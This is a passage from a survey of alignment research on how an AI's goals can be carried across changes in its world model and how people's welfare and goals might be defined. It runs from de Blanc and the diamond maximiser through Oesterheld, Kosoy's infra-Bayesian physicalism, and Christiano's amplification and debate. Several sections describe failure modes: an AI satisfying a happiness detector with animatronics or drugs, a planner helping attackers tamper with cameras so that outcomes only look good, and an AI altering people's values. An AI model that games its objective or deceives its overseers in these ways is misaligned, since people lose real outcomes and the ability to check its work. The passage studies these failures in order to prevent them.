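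The method applies to models with finitely many states and does not use the states' names. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a table A gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models use the same actions and observations, because the agent keeps its motors and sensors.

The translation is a map φ from each state s of the new model to a probability distribution over states t of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average of the old utilities under that distribution:

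U_new(s) = Σ_t φ(t | s) · U_old(t)

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a map ψ from the old model to the new, and requires each model to simulate the other as well as possible. Take a state of the new model, translate it with φ, apply an action in the old model, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold when one starts from the old model, and translated states should lead to the same observations. With 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, de Blanc's criterion amounts to minimising

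Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they come apart.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc searched for φ and ψ by starting from random values and making small improvements. The searches ended in several different places, and the best of ten runs gave this φ:

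| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Translated utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The agent still heads for the right end, which is what most people would want. This case is easy because exactly one square in each model looks like the right end.

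The translation is much less accurate in the middle of the corridor, where the squares look alike. If the goal had been old square 3, the new utilities would be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. An agent that steps right from new square 3 always arrives in new square 4, but predicting that step through the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.50. When new square 3 is translated into the old model and back, it returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276. De Blanc describes this round trip as close to leaving a state unchanged, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not for square 3.

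De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. Even a four-by-four grid of on/off cells has 65,536 states, so a map between two such grids has over four billion entries. The method also doesn't cover new sensors, continuous quantities or models with time steps of different lengths.

Some difficulties would remain even with more computing power. Suppose both models include a coin sealed behind the corridor wall, which never moves and never affects anything the agent observes, and the utility function rewards heads. A map that swaps heads and tails meets de Blanc's criterion as well as one that doesn't, so the method can't determine which state should be rewarded in the new model. Alice's moods affect what she says and does, but the method identifies a state only by how it behaves and what it leads the agent to observe, so it would have trouble telling apart two moods that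 differ little in either respect.

### The diamond maximiser

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, looked for a goal so simple that the only difficulty would be finding it in the model. They chose to make as much diamond as possible, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The page *Ontology identification problem* on Arbital, a website founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, analyzes this example.

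Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not what atoms are made of. In their AI's world model, every atom is an object with a type number and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. Carbon is type 6. One line of code can then test for diamond by counting the objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four others of type 6.

The AI then discovers nuclear physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, but no objects of type 6. The test runs without error and returns zero for every possible future. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, points out that the AI becomes indifferent between all outcomes in the theory it believes, so its choices depend on whatever small probability it still gives to a world with fundamental carbon atoms.

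For example, suppose the AI is 99.9999% sure of nuclear physics. One plan would fill a warehouse with real diamonds, and would make a million units of diamond if the old atomic theory were true. Another plan would make no real diamonds, but two million units under the old theory. The first plan scores 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 and the second scores 2, so the AI picks the second.

Arbital also describes an AI that can't consider nuclear physics because its programmers allowed it only atomic hypotheses. The simplest atomic explanation of its experiments would be a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's webcam. The AI would then try to make diamonds in the imaginary universe that contains the computer.

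A programmer who knows nuclear physics can repair the test by looking for nuclei with six protons. This helps until physicists or the AI find something more fundamental than protons. Arbital calls this the problem of an unknown substrate, and distinguishes it from the problem of an unknown representation, in which someone may know exactly what diamond is but not which numbers in the model stand for it. According to Arbital, the representation will probably cause trouble much sooner, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it finds new physics. In present systems, the representation can change even without such a discovery. If engineers retrain a network from a different random start, its internal numbers generally mean different things.

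A practical AI wouldn't model the world atom by atom either. It would model wings when working on aerodynamics and atoms when working on chemistry, and the test would have to find diamonds at whichever level the AI was using. Soares thought progress would require a better understanding of how to learn such multi-level models.

Arbital suggests several ways to find diamonds again after the AI's model changes. A program could search the model for anything that matches a structural description, such as clusters of six of one thing, six of another and six of a third, each sharing parts with four similar clusters. It could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds, if the model represents causes. Or the AI could ask its programmers, but it would need to find them in its model, and the change may have affected how they are represented too. Soares suggests keeping the labelled examples and reinterpreting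 them under each new model. All of these were sketches, and the later idea of training a reporter to find the correspondence is the same kind of approach.

A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem arises only from the choice of diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a fixed model of physics, which the commenter says nobody would do with a serious goal. If an AI has learned from experience what "programmer" refers to, the same learning process should update the reference when the AI's model of physics changes. According to the commenter, Nick Bostrom independently had the same response.

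The objection is persuasive against one-line tests. People learned what diamonds were centuries before nuclear physics, and they could still identify them after the proton was discovered. But the objection makes everything depend on the learning process, which can pick out the wrong thing while fitting all of its data, as the outline function did in the house. Much also depends on whether a learned model has its own category for diamonds or programmers that survives retraining.

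### From diamonds to people

Even the definition of diamond leaves open whether carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two more neutrons, and the programmers never addressed it because the old model had no neutrons. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of people as indivisible can easily tell the people they know from rocks. Once they describe people as brains with various regions and abilities, they find creatures that have only some of these. More facts about chimpanzees won't settle how much to care about them, so translating "person" into the new terms involves a moral judgment, whereas almost any answer would do for carbon-14.

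Imitation is also a bigger problem for happy people than for diamond. A program that tests for four carbon bonds is hard to fool with something else, because those bonds define diamond. Designers have no such definition for happy people, only signs of happiness. In 2001 Hibbard suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and having a powerful AI produce as much of it as possible. Soares replies that the AI would build huge numbers of cheap animatronic figures, and notes that Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

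Soares explains the failure with three quantities: the number of human-shaped things that appear happy, their size, and their moral worth. In nearly all human experience, things that look like happy people are about two metres tall and matter morally. The recogniser's score depends only on their number, so the AI can push size and moral worth to extremes, and the smallest objects that can smile have very little moral worth. If animatronics are banned, the AI looks for the next easiest way to raise the count, such as drugs, and then direct brain stimulation.

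The AI could ask about features that its training data leave ambiguous, but it has to identify which questions matter. Soares imagines an AI that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation, and asks whether people need brains only after the programmers have lost interest.

An AI that scores outcomes by how satisfied people are with them could alter the people until anything satisfied them. To prevent this, Hibbard proposes in his book that the utility function judge the outcome at one time by the values people hold at another. For example, it could judge next century's world by the values of people today. The AI would then gain nothing by altering people's values, but today's people would have authority over changes that their descendants might have good reasons to make.

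### Several problems under one name

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 master's thesis in philosophy at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argues that researchers had grouped together problems that need different solutions. Some arise when the new model describes the same things in finer or coarser detail. The easiest of these are those where a "bridge law" equates a term in one theory with a term in the other, as when physicists explain heat by the motion of molecules. Equating carbon with atoms that have six protons would be another example.

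Pärnpuu's discussion centres on *multiple realisability*. Pain may correspond to one pattern of activity in Alice's brain, another in Ben's and a third in a chimpanzee's, so no single equation identifies it. An agent could look for injuries and behaviour that the cases share, but Pärnpuu warns that behaviour can mislead when the target is a mental state.

According to Pärnpuu, the hardest cases are those where the two theories share no concepts, as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend held of Newton's physics and Einstein's. A bridge law or more data would not be enough, and the agent would need to understand both theories. This ranking seems doubtful for an agent with practical goals. Pärnpuu notes in the thesis that Newton's and Einstein's theories both account well for the motion of the planets, so an agent that switched from one to the other could match up the planets by their orbits without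 settling what "mass" means. Pain looks harder to match, because people disagree about which creatures feel it even when they agree on the physics.

Other problems arise when the level of detail stays the same but the setting changes. Pärnpuu changes de Blanc's corridor into a grid of four rows, with the top row one square longer than the rest. An agent in the second row that can move only left and right can no longer reach the square furthest to the right, and it is unclear whether the end of its own row should count instead. In a more practical case, an agent that values its work by its effect on the whole world may see no value in driving someone to the office once it learns how large the universe is.

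People can also change the definition of a person. Pärnpuu imagines a health-care agent whose definition of a human being is purely biological. The agent then has to operate on a patient with artificial limbs and a computer chip in the brain. A machine built a few hundred years ago might have had a definition of "person" that excluded slaves. Pärnpuu suggests that an agent could follow such changes by observing how people speak and behave, although this evidence would not help it with undiscovered physics. But in a slave-owning society, the agent would have learned from the same evidence to exclude slaves.

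## Formal definitions that find agents and their welfare in physics, 2015 to 2023

Between 2015 and 2023, a few researchers tried to define agents and their welfare mathematically, without mentioning species, bodies or customs, instead of having an agent learn the word "person" from the society around it. Given a complete description of a physical world, such a definition would return everyone in it and how they fare. It would be an extraction function that someone could write down before seeing the world model.

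### Agents as patterns in a grid

Economists often measure the good of a group by listing its members, giving each a utility function, and adding up the utilities. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2016), Caspar Oesterheld objects that a physical description of the world includes neither the list nor the functions. Brains obey the same laws as everything else, and what people want results from physical processes in their bodies.

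Oesterheld models physics as a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few values, with a rule that computes the grid's next state from its current one. Only the cells and their values are basic, so an agent has to be a *structure*, meaning a finite set of cells with a particular value in each. Because nothing in the grid marks which structures are agents, Oesterheld treats every structure as a candidate and asks what preferences it has.

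With an unfamiliar organism, one could put it in various surroundings and see what it brings about. This needs two corrections. Entropy rises around every organism, but it rises without them too, so raising it is probably not what they want. And a goal that takes pages to describe and fits only this one organism is less plausible than a short one. Bayes' theorem covers both:

P(u | str) = P(str | u) · P(u) / P(str)

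Here str is the structure and u is a utility function over complete histories of the grid. The prior P(u) is higher for functions with short descriptions. P(str | u) is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise u would have put this structure there. No such designer has to exist. The idea comes from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which interprets a thing by asking what it would want if it were rational. (The full formula also includes the time at which the structure exists. Otherwise a structure couldn't care about its own fate without caring equally about every later duplicate in the same place.)

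In one example, a block of four on/off cells sits next to a cell that serves as a lamp. Exactly two of the block's 16 possible patterns light the lamp, and the block contains one of them. The two candidate utility functions are the lamp function, which is 1 if the lamp lights and 0 if it doesn't, and the indifferent function, which is always 0. The indifferent function has a prior of 0.8 and the lamp function 0.2, because a constant is easier to describe.

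A designer who wanted light would pick one of the two working patterns, so this pattern has a probability of 1/2. An indifferent designer would pick any of the 16.

lamp: 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1
indifferent: 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.05

The probability that the block's goal is a lit lamp is therefore 0.1 / 0.15 = 2/3. If 12 of the 16 patterns had lit the lamp, the same calculation would give only 1/4, just above the prior. This correction for entropy is needed because an effect that would probably have happened anyway is weak evidence of a goal.

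A structure's welfare is then the average of the candidate utilities, weighted by their probabilities. With H for the history of the grid,

welfare(str) = Σ_u P(u | str) · u(H)

In the example, the block's welfare is 2/3 if the lamp lights and 0 if something drifts past and breaks it. The value of a whole history is the sum of this welfare over all structures at all times. Nobody has to separate agents from other things, because for a structure that does nothing in particular, most of the probability should go to constant functions, which make no difference to any choice. A rock scores perfectly on the function "1 if this exact rock lies exactly here", but that function needs a long description and so has a tiny prior probability.

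The sum can overcount people because it includes every finite set of cells. Alice's body is one structure, Alice without her left thumb is another, and Alice together with her chair is a third. If each of them gets much of its probability from Alice's goals, she counts an astronomical number of times, and a large person counts for far more than a small one. The scale of each utility function is also arbitrary, so doubling u leaves the preferences the same but makes them count twice as much in the total. Oesterheld leaves this problem open.

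Nobody can compute the total either, even for a small grid, because the simplicity prior is uncomputable. Oesterheld acknowledges that trivial agents with trivial preferences might therefore dominate the total without anyone noticing. A planner would have a reason to cause this, since a grid tiled with lamps and blocks that light them might score higher than a city full of people. niplav (2023), a pseudonymous critic of preference utilitarianism, imagines a preference for as many copies of itself as possible. If future preferences count, the best universe might be one filled with those copies.

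Even a correct list of agents and their goals might not be enough to work out how well they fare. niplav points out that evolution behaves somewhat like an agent, but we feel no duty to store large amounts of DNA for its sake. People bred or raised to be extremely glad to have been born would score highly on preference satisfaction even if they didn't enjoy their lives much.

### Happiness as a belief

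Two years later Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), changed the formula to measure happiness. He assumed that people are happy to the extent that they believe their preferences to be fulfilled:

happiness(a) = Σ_u P(u | a) · E[u(H) | a]

Here, a is the agent's complete physical state, including the state of its brain. E[u(H) | a] is the average of u over all possible histories that contain an agent in exactly this state. This average is meant to reflect what the agent believes, because brains usually get into their states by learning. If brains in Anna's state mostly occur in histories where the environment is in ruins, then Anna probably believes that it is in ruins. If she cares about the environment above all, she counts as unhappy under the formula.

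Suppose Alice's only desire is for her brother abroad to be alive. He died a year ago, and a cousin has been forging cheerful letters from him since. Under the 2016 formula, her welfare is 0 because her brother is dead. Under the 2018 formula, it depends on how often someone with a brain like hers has a living brother. If the brother is alive in 99% of the possible histories that contain such a brain, her welfare is 0.99. A hedonist would accept this answer because Alice is contented.

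In a variant of this case, the cousin makes a mistake, and the letters carry a local postmark. Alice's memory has stored the postmark, though she has never thought about it. Anyone who could read her whole brain would realise that the letters are fake. The brother is alive in perhaps 5% of the histories that contain this exact brain, so Alice's score drops to 0.05, although she is as contented as before.

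Oesterheld himself raises the objection that people can't consult their entire physical state, let alone draw the best conclusions from it. He gives the example of Bob, who knows accident statistics that imply he has a 0.01% chance of dying in a car crash next year. Bob considers himself a better driver than most and puts the chance at 0.0001%. The formula uses the higher number, so it underestimates his happiness.

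The score also depends on how common a deception is. If half of the possible brains in Alice's state belonged to people whose brothers were dead and whose letters were forged, she would score 0.5 without feeling any different.

Other problems concern the link between belief and feeling. Winning the lottery makes people very happy for a while, but the formula gives a belief the same weight after ten years as on the first day. Oesterheld considers giving more weight to recent changes in belief, as Daswani and Leike did in a 2015 definition of happiness for reinforcement learners. But to compare Alice's beliefs today with yesterday's, the formula would have to recognise two physical structures as the same person. It also counts the pleasure of a warm bath only as evidence that some preference has been met.

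Oesterheld's main suggestion is to look at the algorithm that Alice's brain carries out and ignore the rest of her body. This requires a way of ascribing beliefs to the computation and a rule for determining which computations a physical system carries out. The triviality argument about rocks makes such a rule hard to state.

### Goals and errors in the same behaviour

Both formulas assume a roughly rational designer, but people make systematic mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked whether an observer could work out a person's goals and mistakes together, guided only by a preference for simple explanations. They assumed the observer already knows the person's *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing more to learn by watching her.

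To explain a policy, the observer needs a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a decision procedure p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her biases. (They call p a "planner".) A pair fits if p(R) is the policy. Suppose that Alice goes for a run on dry evenings and stays on the sofa on wet ones, though she wants to be fit and regrets it. At least five pairs fit:

| Decision procedure | Reward function | Alice, on this account |
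|---|---|---|
| Pursues its goal, but gives in to rain | Being fit | Wants to run and sometimes fails |
| Does what Alice does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Alice does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything she does |
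| Reverses its goal, then acts as in the top row | Being unfit | Wants to be unfit and mostly fails |

A preference for simplicity does not eliminate the silly accounts. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Once a program produces the simplest pair that fits, a few more lines of code can apply p to R to produce Alice's policy. Each of the three accounts in the middle of the table needs only this policy and a trivial rule, which adds another few lines, so all three are within a few bits of the shortest possible explanation. Reversing the signs of both p and R also takes a few lines, so the account in the bottom row is about as simple as the true one.

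This much has been proven for any programming language in which those extra steps are short. "About as simple" still allows a difference of several bits, and under a simplicity prior a ten-bit difference gives odds of about a thousand to one. The proof does not establish which account those odds would favour.

They conjecture, but don't prove, that the true account is much longer than the silly ones. They argue that a true account has to give the size of every bias in every situation. For example, it has to explain why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that human judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions. An account that matches those judgments therefore contains information that isn't in the policy. If the conjecture is true, a simplicity prior gives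 the silly accounts more probability than the true one.

To solve this problem, an observer needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*, assumptions about goals or rationality that no observation could establish. People must share some of them, because they often agree about what others want and when others make mistakes. The most common one in machine learning is that people choose well except for random mistakes. It is false for Alice, whose mistakes all happen in the rain. Researchers have also included particular biases, such as impatience, in the decision procedure and inferred their strength along with the preferences. This method accounts only for the biases they include.

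Oesterheld's assumption of a rational designer is also normative. It rules out the hypothesis that Alice wants to be unfit, because a designer with that aim would not have made someone who runs. But a designer who wanted her to be fit would not have made her stay in on wet evenings, so the method gives some probability to utility functions on which she wants to stay on the sofa.

The theorem is about behaviour alone. A detailed world model would also contain Alice's neurons, so an observer could reject any account whose steps don't match what happens in her brain. That is an advantage over watching her from outside, but someone would still have to decide which of those steps are wants and which are mistakes.

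### Which computations the universe runs

Anyone interpreting Alice's choices must first establish that the physics contains her. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, 2021) proposes a test for whether a universe runs a given program, then defines utility in terms of which programs the universe runs.

This work starts from a problem with agents like AIXI, which describe the world through their own actions and observations. The laws of physics are not stated in terms of a camera's pixels, so such an agent also needs a bridging hypothesis that connects the physics to its pixels. It can then form strange theories such as "If all my pixels go black, the laws of physics change." This theory is short when stated in terms of pixels, so the agent takes seriously the possibility that throwing a towel over the camera would change physics. In terms of particles, the same theory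 would need a long description of the camera. A utility function that depends on a map from physical states to, say, paperclips has the same problem.

Kosoy and Appel therefore attach value to computations, and their agent's utility function doesn't refer to physics. A universe made of atoms and one made of quantum fields can run the same program, so the utility function can stay the same when the agent's theory of physics changes. De Blanc's agent had to translate its utility function from each model to the next, while Kosoy and Appel's agent works out which programs run under each new theory.

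The definition of "runs" starts with a set of imaginary answer sheets, each of which gives a result for every program. Only one sheet is entirely correct. The definition rules out every sheet that conflicts with something in the physical history of the universe. If all the remaining sheets agree on a program's result, the universe runs that program. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a later article on the same theory, uses 7 × 9 as an example. If 63 tiles lie in a 7-by-9 rectangle somewhere, they rule out every sheet that gives 42 as the answer. If nobody ever does the calculation and nothing else depends on it, sheets with different answers remain, and the universe doesn't run it. The same test applies to a program that describes all of someone's neurons and receives the sensations of a kiss in a thunderstorm. If the remaining sheets all agree on the brain's exact response, then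 the kiss happened under this definition.

In practice, an agent is unsure about both programs and physics. The *bridge transform* takes the agent's joint beliefs about them and returns beliefs about which programs run, by checking whether a program's result could have been different with the physics unchanged.

For example, suppose a program computes whether Alice laughs or cries at some news, and the only physical fact is whether her handkerchief is wet at noon. The handkerchief is wet with probability 0.9 if the program returns "cries" and 0.3 if it returns "laughs".

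| | Wet | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Program returns "cries" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Program returns "laughs" | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Shared by both | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The two rows overlap in 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 of their probability, and in that overlap the handkerchief is the same whatever the program returns. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the most probability the agent can give to the program not running, so the program runs with probability at least 0.6.

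A rock doesn't run Alice by this test, since the rock would be the same whatever her program returned. But the test depends only on a program's results, so if an enormous table listed all of Alice's responses, the universe would count as running the program that returns them, even without a brain. Designers who think that feelings depend on what happens inside a brain would have to attach value to programs that also return the inner steps.

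Ordinary probabilities don't work here because an agent that is certain that 2 + 2 = 4 has ruled out every other answer before it looks at the physics, so every universe would count as computing the sum. Kosoy and Appel instead represent the agent's beliefs as sets of probability distributions. The agent has no opinion about which distribution in the set is right, and it prepares for the worst of them. This is the "infra-Bayesian" part of the name.

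Kosoy and Appel consider an agent that wants gliders, which are small travelling patterns in the cellular automaton called the Game of Life. For this agent, they count a stretch of the game as real if the universe runs the program that computes it. A diamond maximiser would use a physical theory in which someone has defined diamond. They suggest that human values similarly rest on a "theory of people" that is implicit in our brains. But nobody has written that theory down as a program, and doing so would mean solving most of the original problem. How to handle a theory that involves chance was also an open question.

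A worse problem with the 2021 version was that utility could never go down when more programs ran. This was because the bridge transform could show that a program runs but never that it doesn't, since a closer look at the physics might always reveal that something depends on the program's result. In the discussion below *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy gives the example of an agent that cares about two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Having both must be at least as good as having either, and having neither must be the worst outcome, whatever the agent thinks of the red room. If the red room is replaced with agony, a universe where Alice is in agony can't be worse than one where she never existed.

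Kosoy and Appel found this odd, and one response they considered was to accept it. They argued that it might do little harm in practice, since an AI would rarely have to choose between the end of everything and something worse. This argument offers little reassurance if the utility function is about wellbeing, because adding a miserable person to a happy population would never lower the score.

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose mathematics is also Kosoy's, removes the restriction. Its new transform assumes that the universe runs as few programs as the physics allows, which makes it possible to conclude that a program isn't running. Kosoy and Appel had thought of a similar repair in 2021 but expected it to interfere with learning. The new version does have an awkward feature of this kind, because an agent that knows nothing about how programs and physics are connected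 confidently concludes that there is no connection. The article proves that the new definition is consistent in several respects, for instance that a mixture of valid hypotheses is valid. According to the article, there is still no theory of how such an agent learns, including any bound on how much it loses while learning.

### Competence as evidence of a goal

A universe runs an enormous number of programs, and most of them don't want anything. Kosoy and Appel define a program's *intelligence* relative to a utility function U by how rarely a random policy does as well. With π for the program's policy,

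g(π, U) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy scores at least as high as π, by U)

If one random policy in 1,024 does as well, g is 10 bits. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) combines this measure with a preference for simple goals to infer what someone wants. Write K(U) for the length in bits of the shortest description of U. Then

P(U | π) ∝ 2^(g(π, U) − K(U))

A goal is likely if the person is much better at it than its simplicity would lead one to expect. This is a normative assumption, and it gets rid of the silly accounts of Alice. Suppose that describing her whole policy takes 1,000 bits, which is absurdly few, and that random policies also tend to be simple. The numbers might be:

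| What Alice wants | K(U) | g | g − K(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be fit | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| To be unfit | 100 | 0 | −100 |
| To be fit, and to stay in on wet evenings | 120 | 170 | 50 |

Alice is perfect at the goal of doing exactly what she does, but describing that goal takes as many bits as her competence at it earns. If her goal were to be unfit, almost any random policy would achieve it better than hers. The goal of being fit scores much higher than either.

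In the bottom row, adding "stay in on wet evenings" to Alice's goal takes 20 bits. It also makes her look more competent by about the same amount, because a random policy needs about 20 extra bits to do the same. So we can't use the formula to tell whether staying on the sofa is a lapse or something she wants.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that mistakes will show up as lower intelligence, not as odd exceptions in the goal. It adds that the right balance between simplicity and competence probably isn't one to one, and suggests finding it by trial on simpler agents. If each bit of K(U) counted 1.2 times, the goal of being fit would score 30 and the same goal with the exception would score 26, so Alice's time on the sofa would count as a lapse. But the scores would be the same if she truly loved quiet evenings in the rain, and the formula would then wrongly count them as lapses.

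### Picking out the user

Kosoy built an alignment proposal on these definitions, first called PreDCA and later *physicalist superimitation*. The AI would work out what one person, the user, wants and then pursue it better than the user could.

For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI applies the bridge transform to get the programs that run, and keeps those intelligent enough to count as agents. It then uses cause and effect to find the user among them. One program influences another if its result determines whether the other runs, or on what input. The AI starts out in a room with the user, who reads its output on a screen while it watches through a camera. The two therefore influence each other quickly and directly, and during the AI's first moments no other agent interacts with it this way. The AI may end up serving an insect in the room if the threshold for agency is too low.

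The AI then considers only the user, Alice, as she was before it began to influence her, so it gains nothing by changing her later. Hibbard's proposal to rely on people's earlier values works the same way. A program specifies a response to every input, so the program that describes the earlier Alice also covers situations she never met. Finally, the AI infers her utility function and maximises it.

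Several steps have no proof. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions must be nearly the same if the same policy is ideal for both, but this was false as she first stated it. Two functions can agree on everything that can happen under the policy, while one of them is zero after some action that the policy never takes. The policy can still be ideal for both. Alice's choices therefore reveal little about how bad a future is if she would always avoid it, and a powerful planner can reach futures that she never had to choose between.

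The AI can presumably recover Alice's goals exactly only if she pursues them almost perfectly, but then it has no room to improve on her. Kosoy proposes giving the AI some advantage over her, such as much faster computation, which requires a theory of agents that reason about their own computations. A further conjecture is that two such agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence will come to agree. If they don't, the AI could pursue Alice's goals based on beliefs that she would reject. The method also has yet to be extended from one user to many.

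### A detector for learned models

The work above gives no method for finding a program inside a trained neural network. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a product of a mentoring scheme for alignment researchers, proposes a simplified version of Kosoy's plan for that setting. It assumes an AI with a learned world model and a separate search over actions, so the AI's utility function takes sequences of the model's internal states as input.

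An "Agentometer" and a program that recognises the human operator run on the world model while it trains. Together they use the model to estimate the operator's policy. A "Utiliscope" turns that estimate into a probability distribution over the operator's utility functions, using the formula with g and K(U). Once the result is good enough, the designers connect it to the search. In principle the estimate draws on everything the model has learned, including psychology and neuroscience, as well as on what the operator has done.

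The researchers tried the inference on a small example, with short lists of possible policies, environments and utility functions. In that example the agent was already separate from its environment, so they didn't have to find it first. For a real network, they didn't know, even in principle, how to identify the programs it runs. To compute g, they would also have to replace the operator's policy in the model with a random one and run the model forward. With V-JEPA 2, this would mean finding Alice in the model's state and replacing her behaviour without changing the room around her.

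Even if the Agentometer worked, it might identify too many things as agents. Chess programs, thermometers and evolution may all have simpler goals than a human and pursue them more competently, so the method would depend on recognising the operator correctly. The results would also depend on the choice of test environments. If the detector starts from the model's present situation, someone who is about to die looks incompetent at everything. If it gives more weight to simple environments, it scores agents highly for doing well in worlds nothing like ours. Simplicity is also now relative to the network's internal states, in which a strange goal might have a shorter description than a human one.

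The people who worked on the proposal became more doubtful about it. One now thought the key obstacle to putting it into practice was finding agents in the world model and replacing them, a problem he or she believed Kosoy's theory solved only in principle. Another had come to think that advanced AI was unlikely to have the separate parts the proposal needs. A third wanted more experiments on whether the definitions apply to neural networks.

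A commenter questioned whether formal definitions were needed. Anyone who understood a network well enough to build an Agentometer, the commenter argued, could instead show the AI footage of the operator and see which set of preferences became active inside it. This might not work if a very advanced AI stopped representing people as agents with preferences, but the commenter said the Agentometer would then presumably fail to find them too.

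## Universality and what the simulation knows, 2019 to 2020

Paul Christiano considered an overseer that would know all the information in a world model. Such an overseer could supply the utility function with information about how people fare, so nobody would need a formula that defines people.

In March 2018 Christiano described a powerful but probably unsafe AI system to use as a benchmark. The further a safe system fell short of it, he argued, the stronger the competitive pressure to give up on safety. The benchmark system has three parts, which are trained together. A generative model learns to predict observations from past observations and actions. A policy and a value function guide a search through possible actions, much as in the game-playing program AlphaZero. A reward function learns from the scores people give to sequences of actions and the observations the model predicts for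 them.

Because this reward function scores predicted observations, Christiano expected the system to find futures that merely look good on a screen. People couldn't count on spotting a bad plan, because a capable planner's actions would be too complicated to follow. For example, the planner might help an outside attacker tamper with the cameras. The model might well represent the tampering, since it has to predict what the cameras will show, but the reward function receives only the predicted observations.

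### Amplification, HCH and debate

Christiano wanted an overseer that improves along with the AI. In *amplification*, a person answers a hard question with the help of an AI assistant, perhaps consulting it thousands of times in an hour. Together they are much slower than the assistant alone but, Christiano hopes, much smarter. Developers train a new, fast assistant from this slow process, give it to the person, and repeat.

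*HCH*, short for "humans consulting HCH", is an idealised limit of this process. A person splits a question into subquestions and passes them to other people, who can do the same, forming an arbitrarily large tree. For example, a person who is asked whether a plan is good for Alice might pass on one question about her health and another about her friendships.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AIs argue over an answer before a human judge. Each can attack a single step in the other's case, so the dispute narrows until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. One AI says a function returns a wrong value, and after a few exchanges the two disagree only about which version of a library is in use. The judge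 can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

All of these schemes assume that enough people, taking small enough steps, can follow any reasoning that works. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, tried to define what would make this true. Roughly, a question-answerer is *universal* if it is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation. To make this exact, he needed to define what a computation believes and when one set of beliefs is better informed than another.

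### What a computation believes

An overseer, A, examines a computation, C. We find out what A believes by asking it. This wouldn't work if A lied or spoke only Spanish, but designers can choose an A for which it works.

We can't ask a chess program or a physics simulation what it believes. Any procedure for saying what such a computation believes is an *ascription*, and Christiano gives several examples. We could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its moves that it believes a certain line is lost. We could also ask how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program prints 1 when given 113327, and would have printed 0 if that number had been composite, then in some sense it knows that 113327 is prime. Christiano isn't sure that anyone can make this precise, since 113327 could not have been composite. We could also ascribe beliefs to one part of a program rather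 than the whole.

Different procedures ascribe different beliefs to C. The beliefs ascribed to a chess program based on its moves, for instance, depend on whether its goal is taken to be winning or playing like a human. Christiano requires A to be better informed than every set of beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to C, rather than choosing one procedure.

A commenter objected that deducing beliefs from outputs is as hopeless as deducing preferences from them, the problem in Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem, so the interpreter would be deciding what the computation believes. Answering a similar question, Christiano said he doesn't assume there is a fact about what a computation believes. Someone may say that an adding machine has opinions about what pleases God, but this makes no difference to A, because nobody has any reason to expect those opinions to be true. The only beliefs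 that are hard to match are those that are accurate because of work C did. This answers most of the objection, since A never has to find the one correct interpretation.

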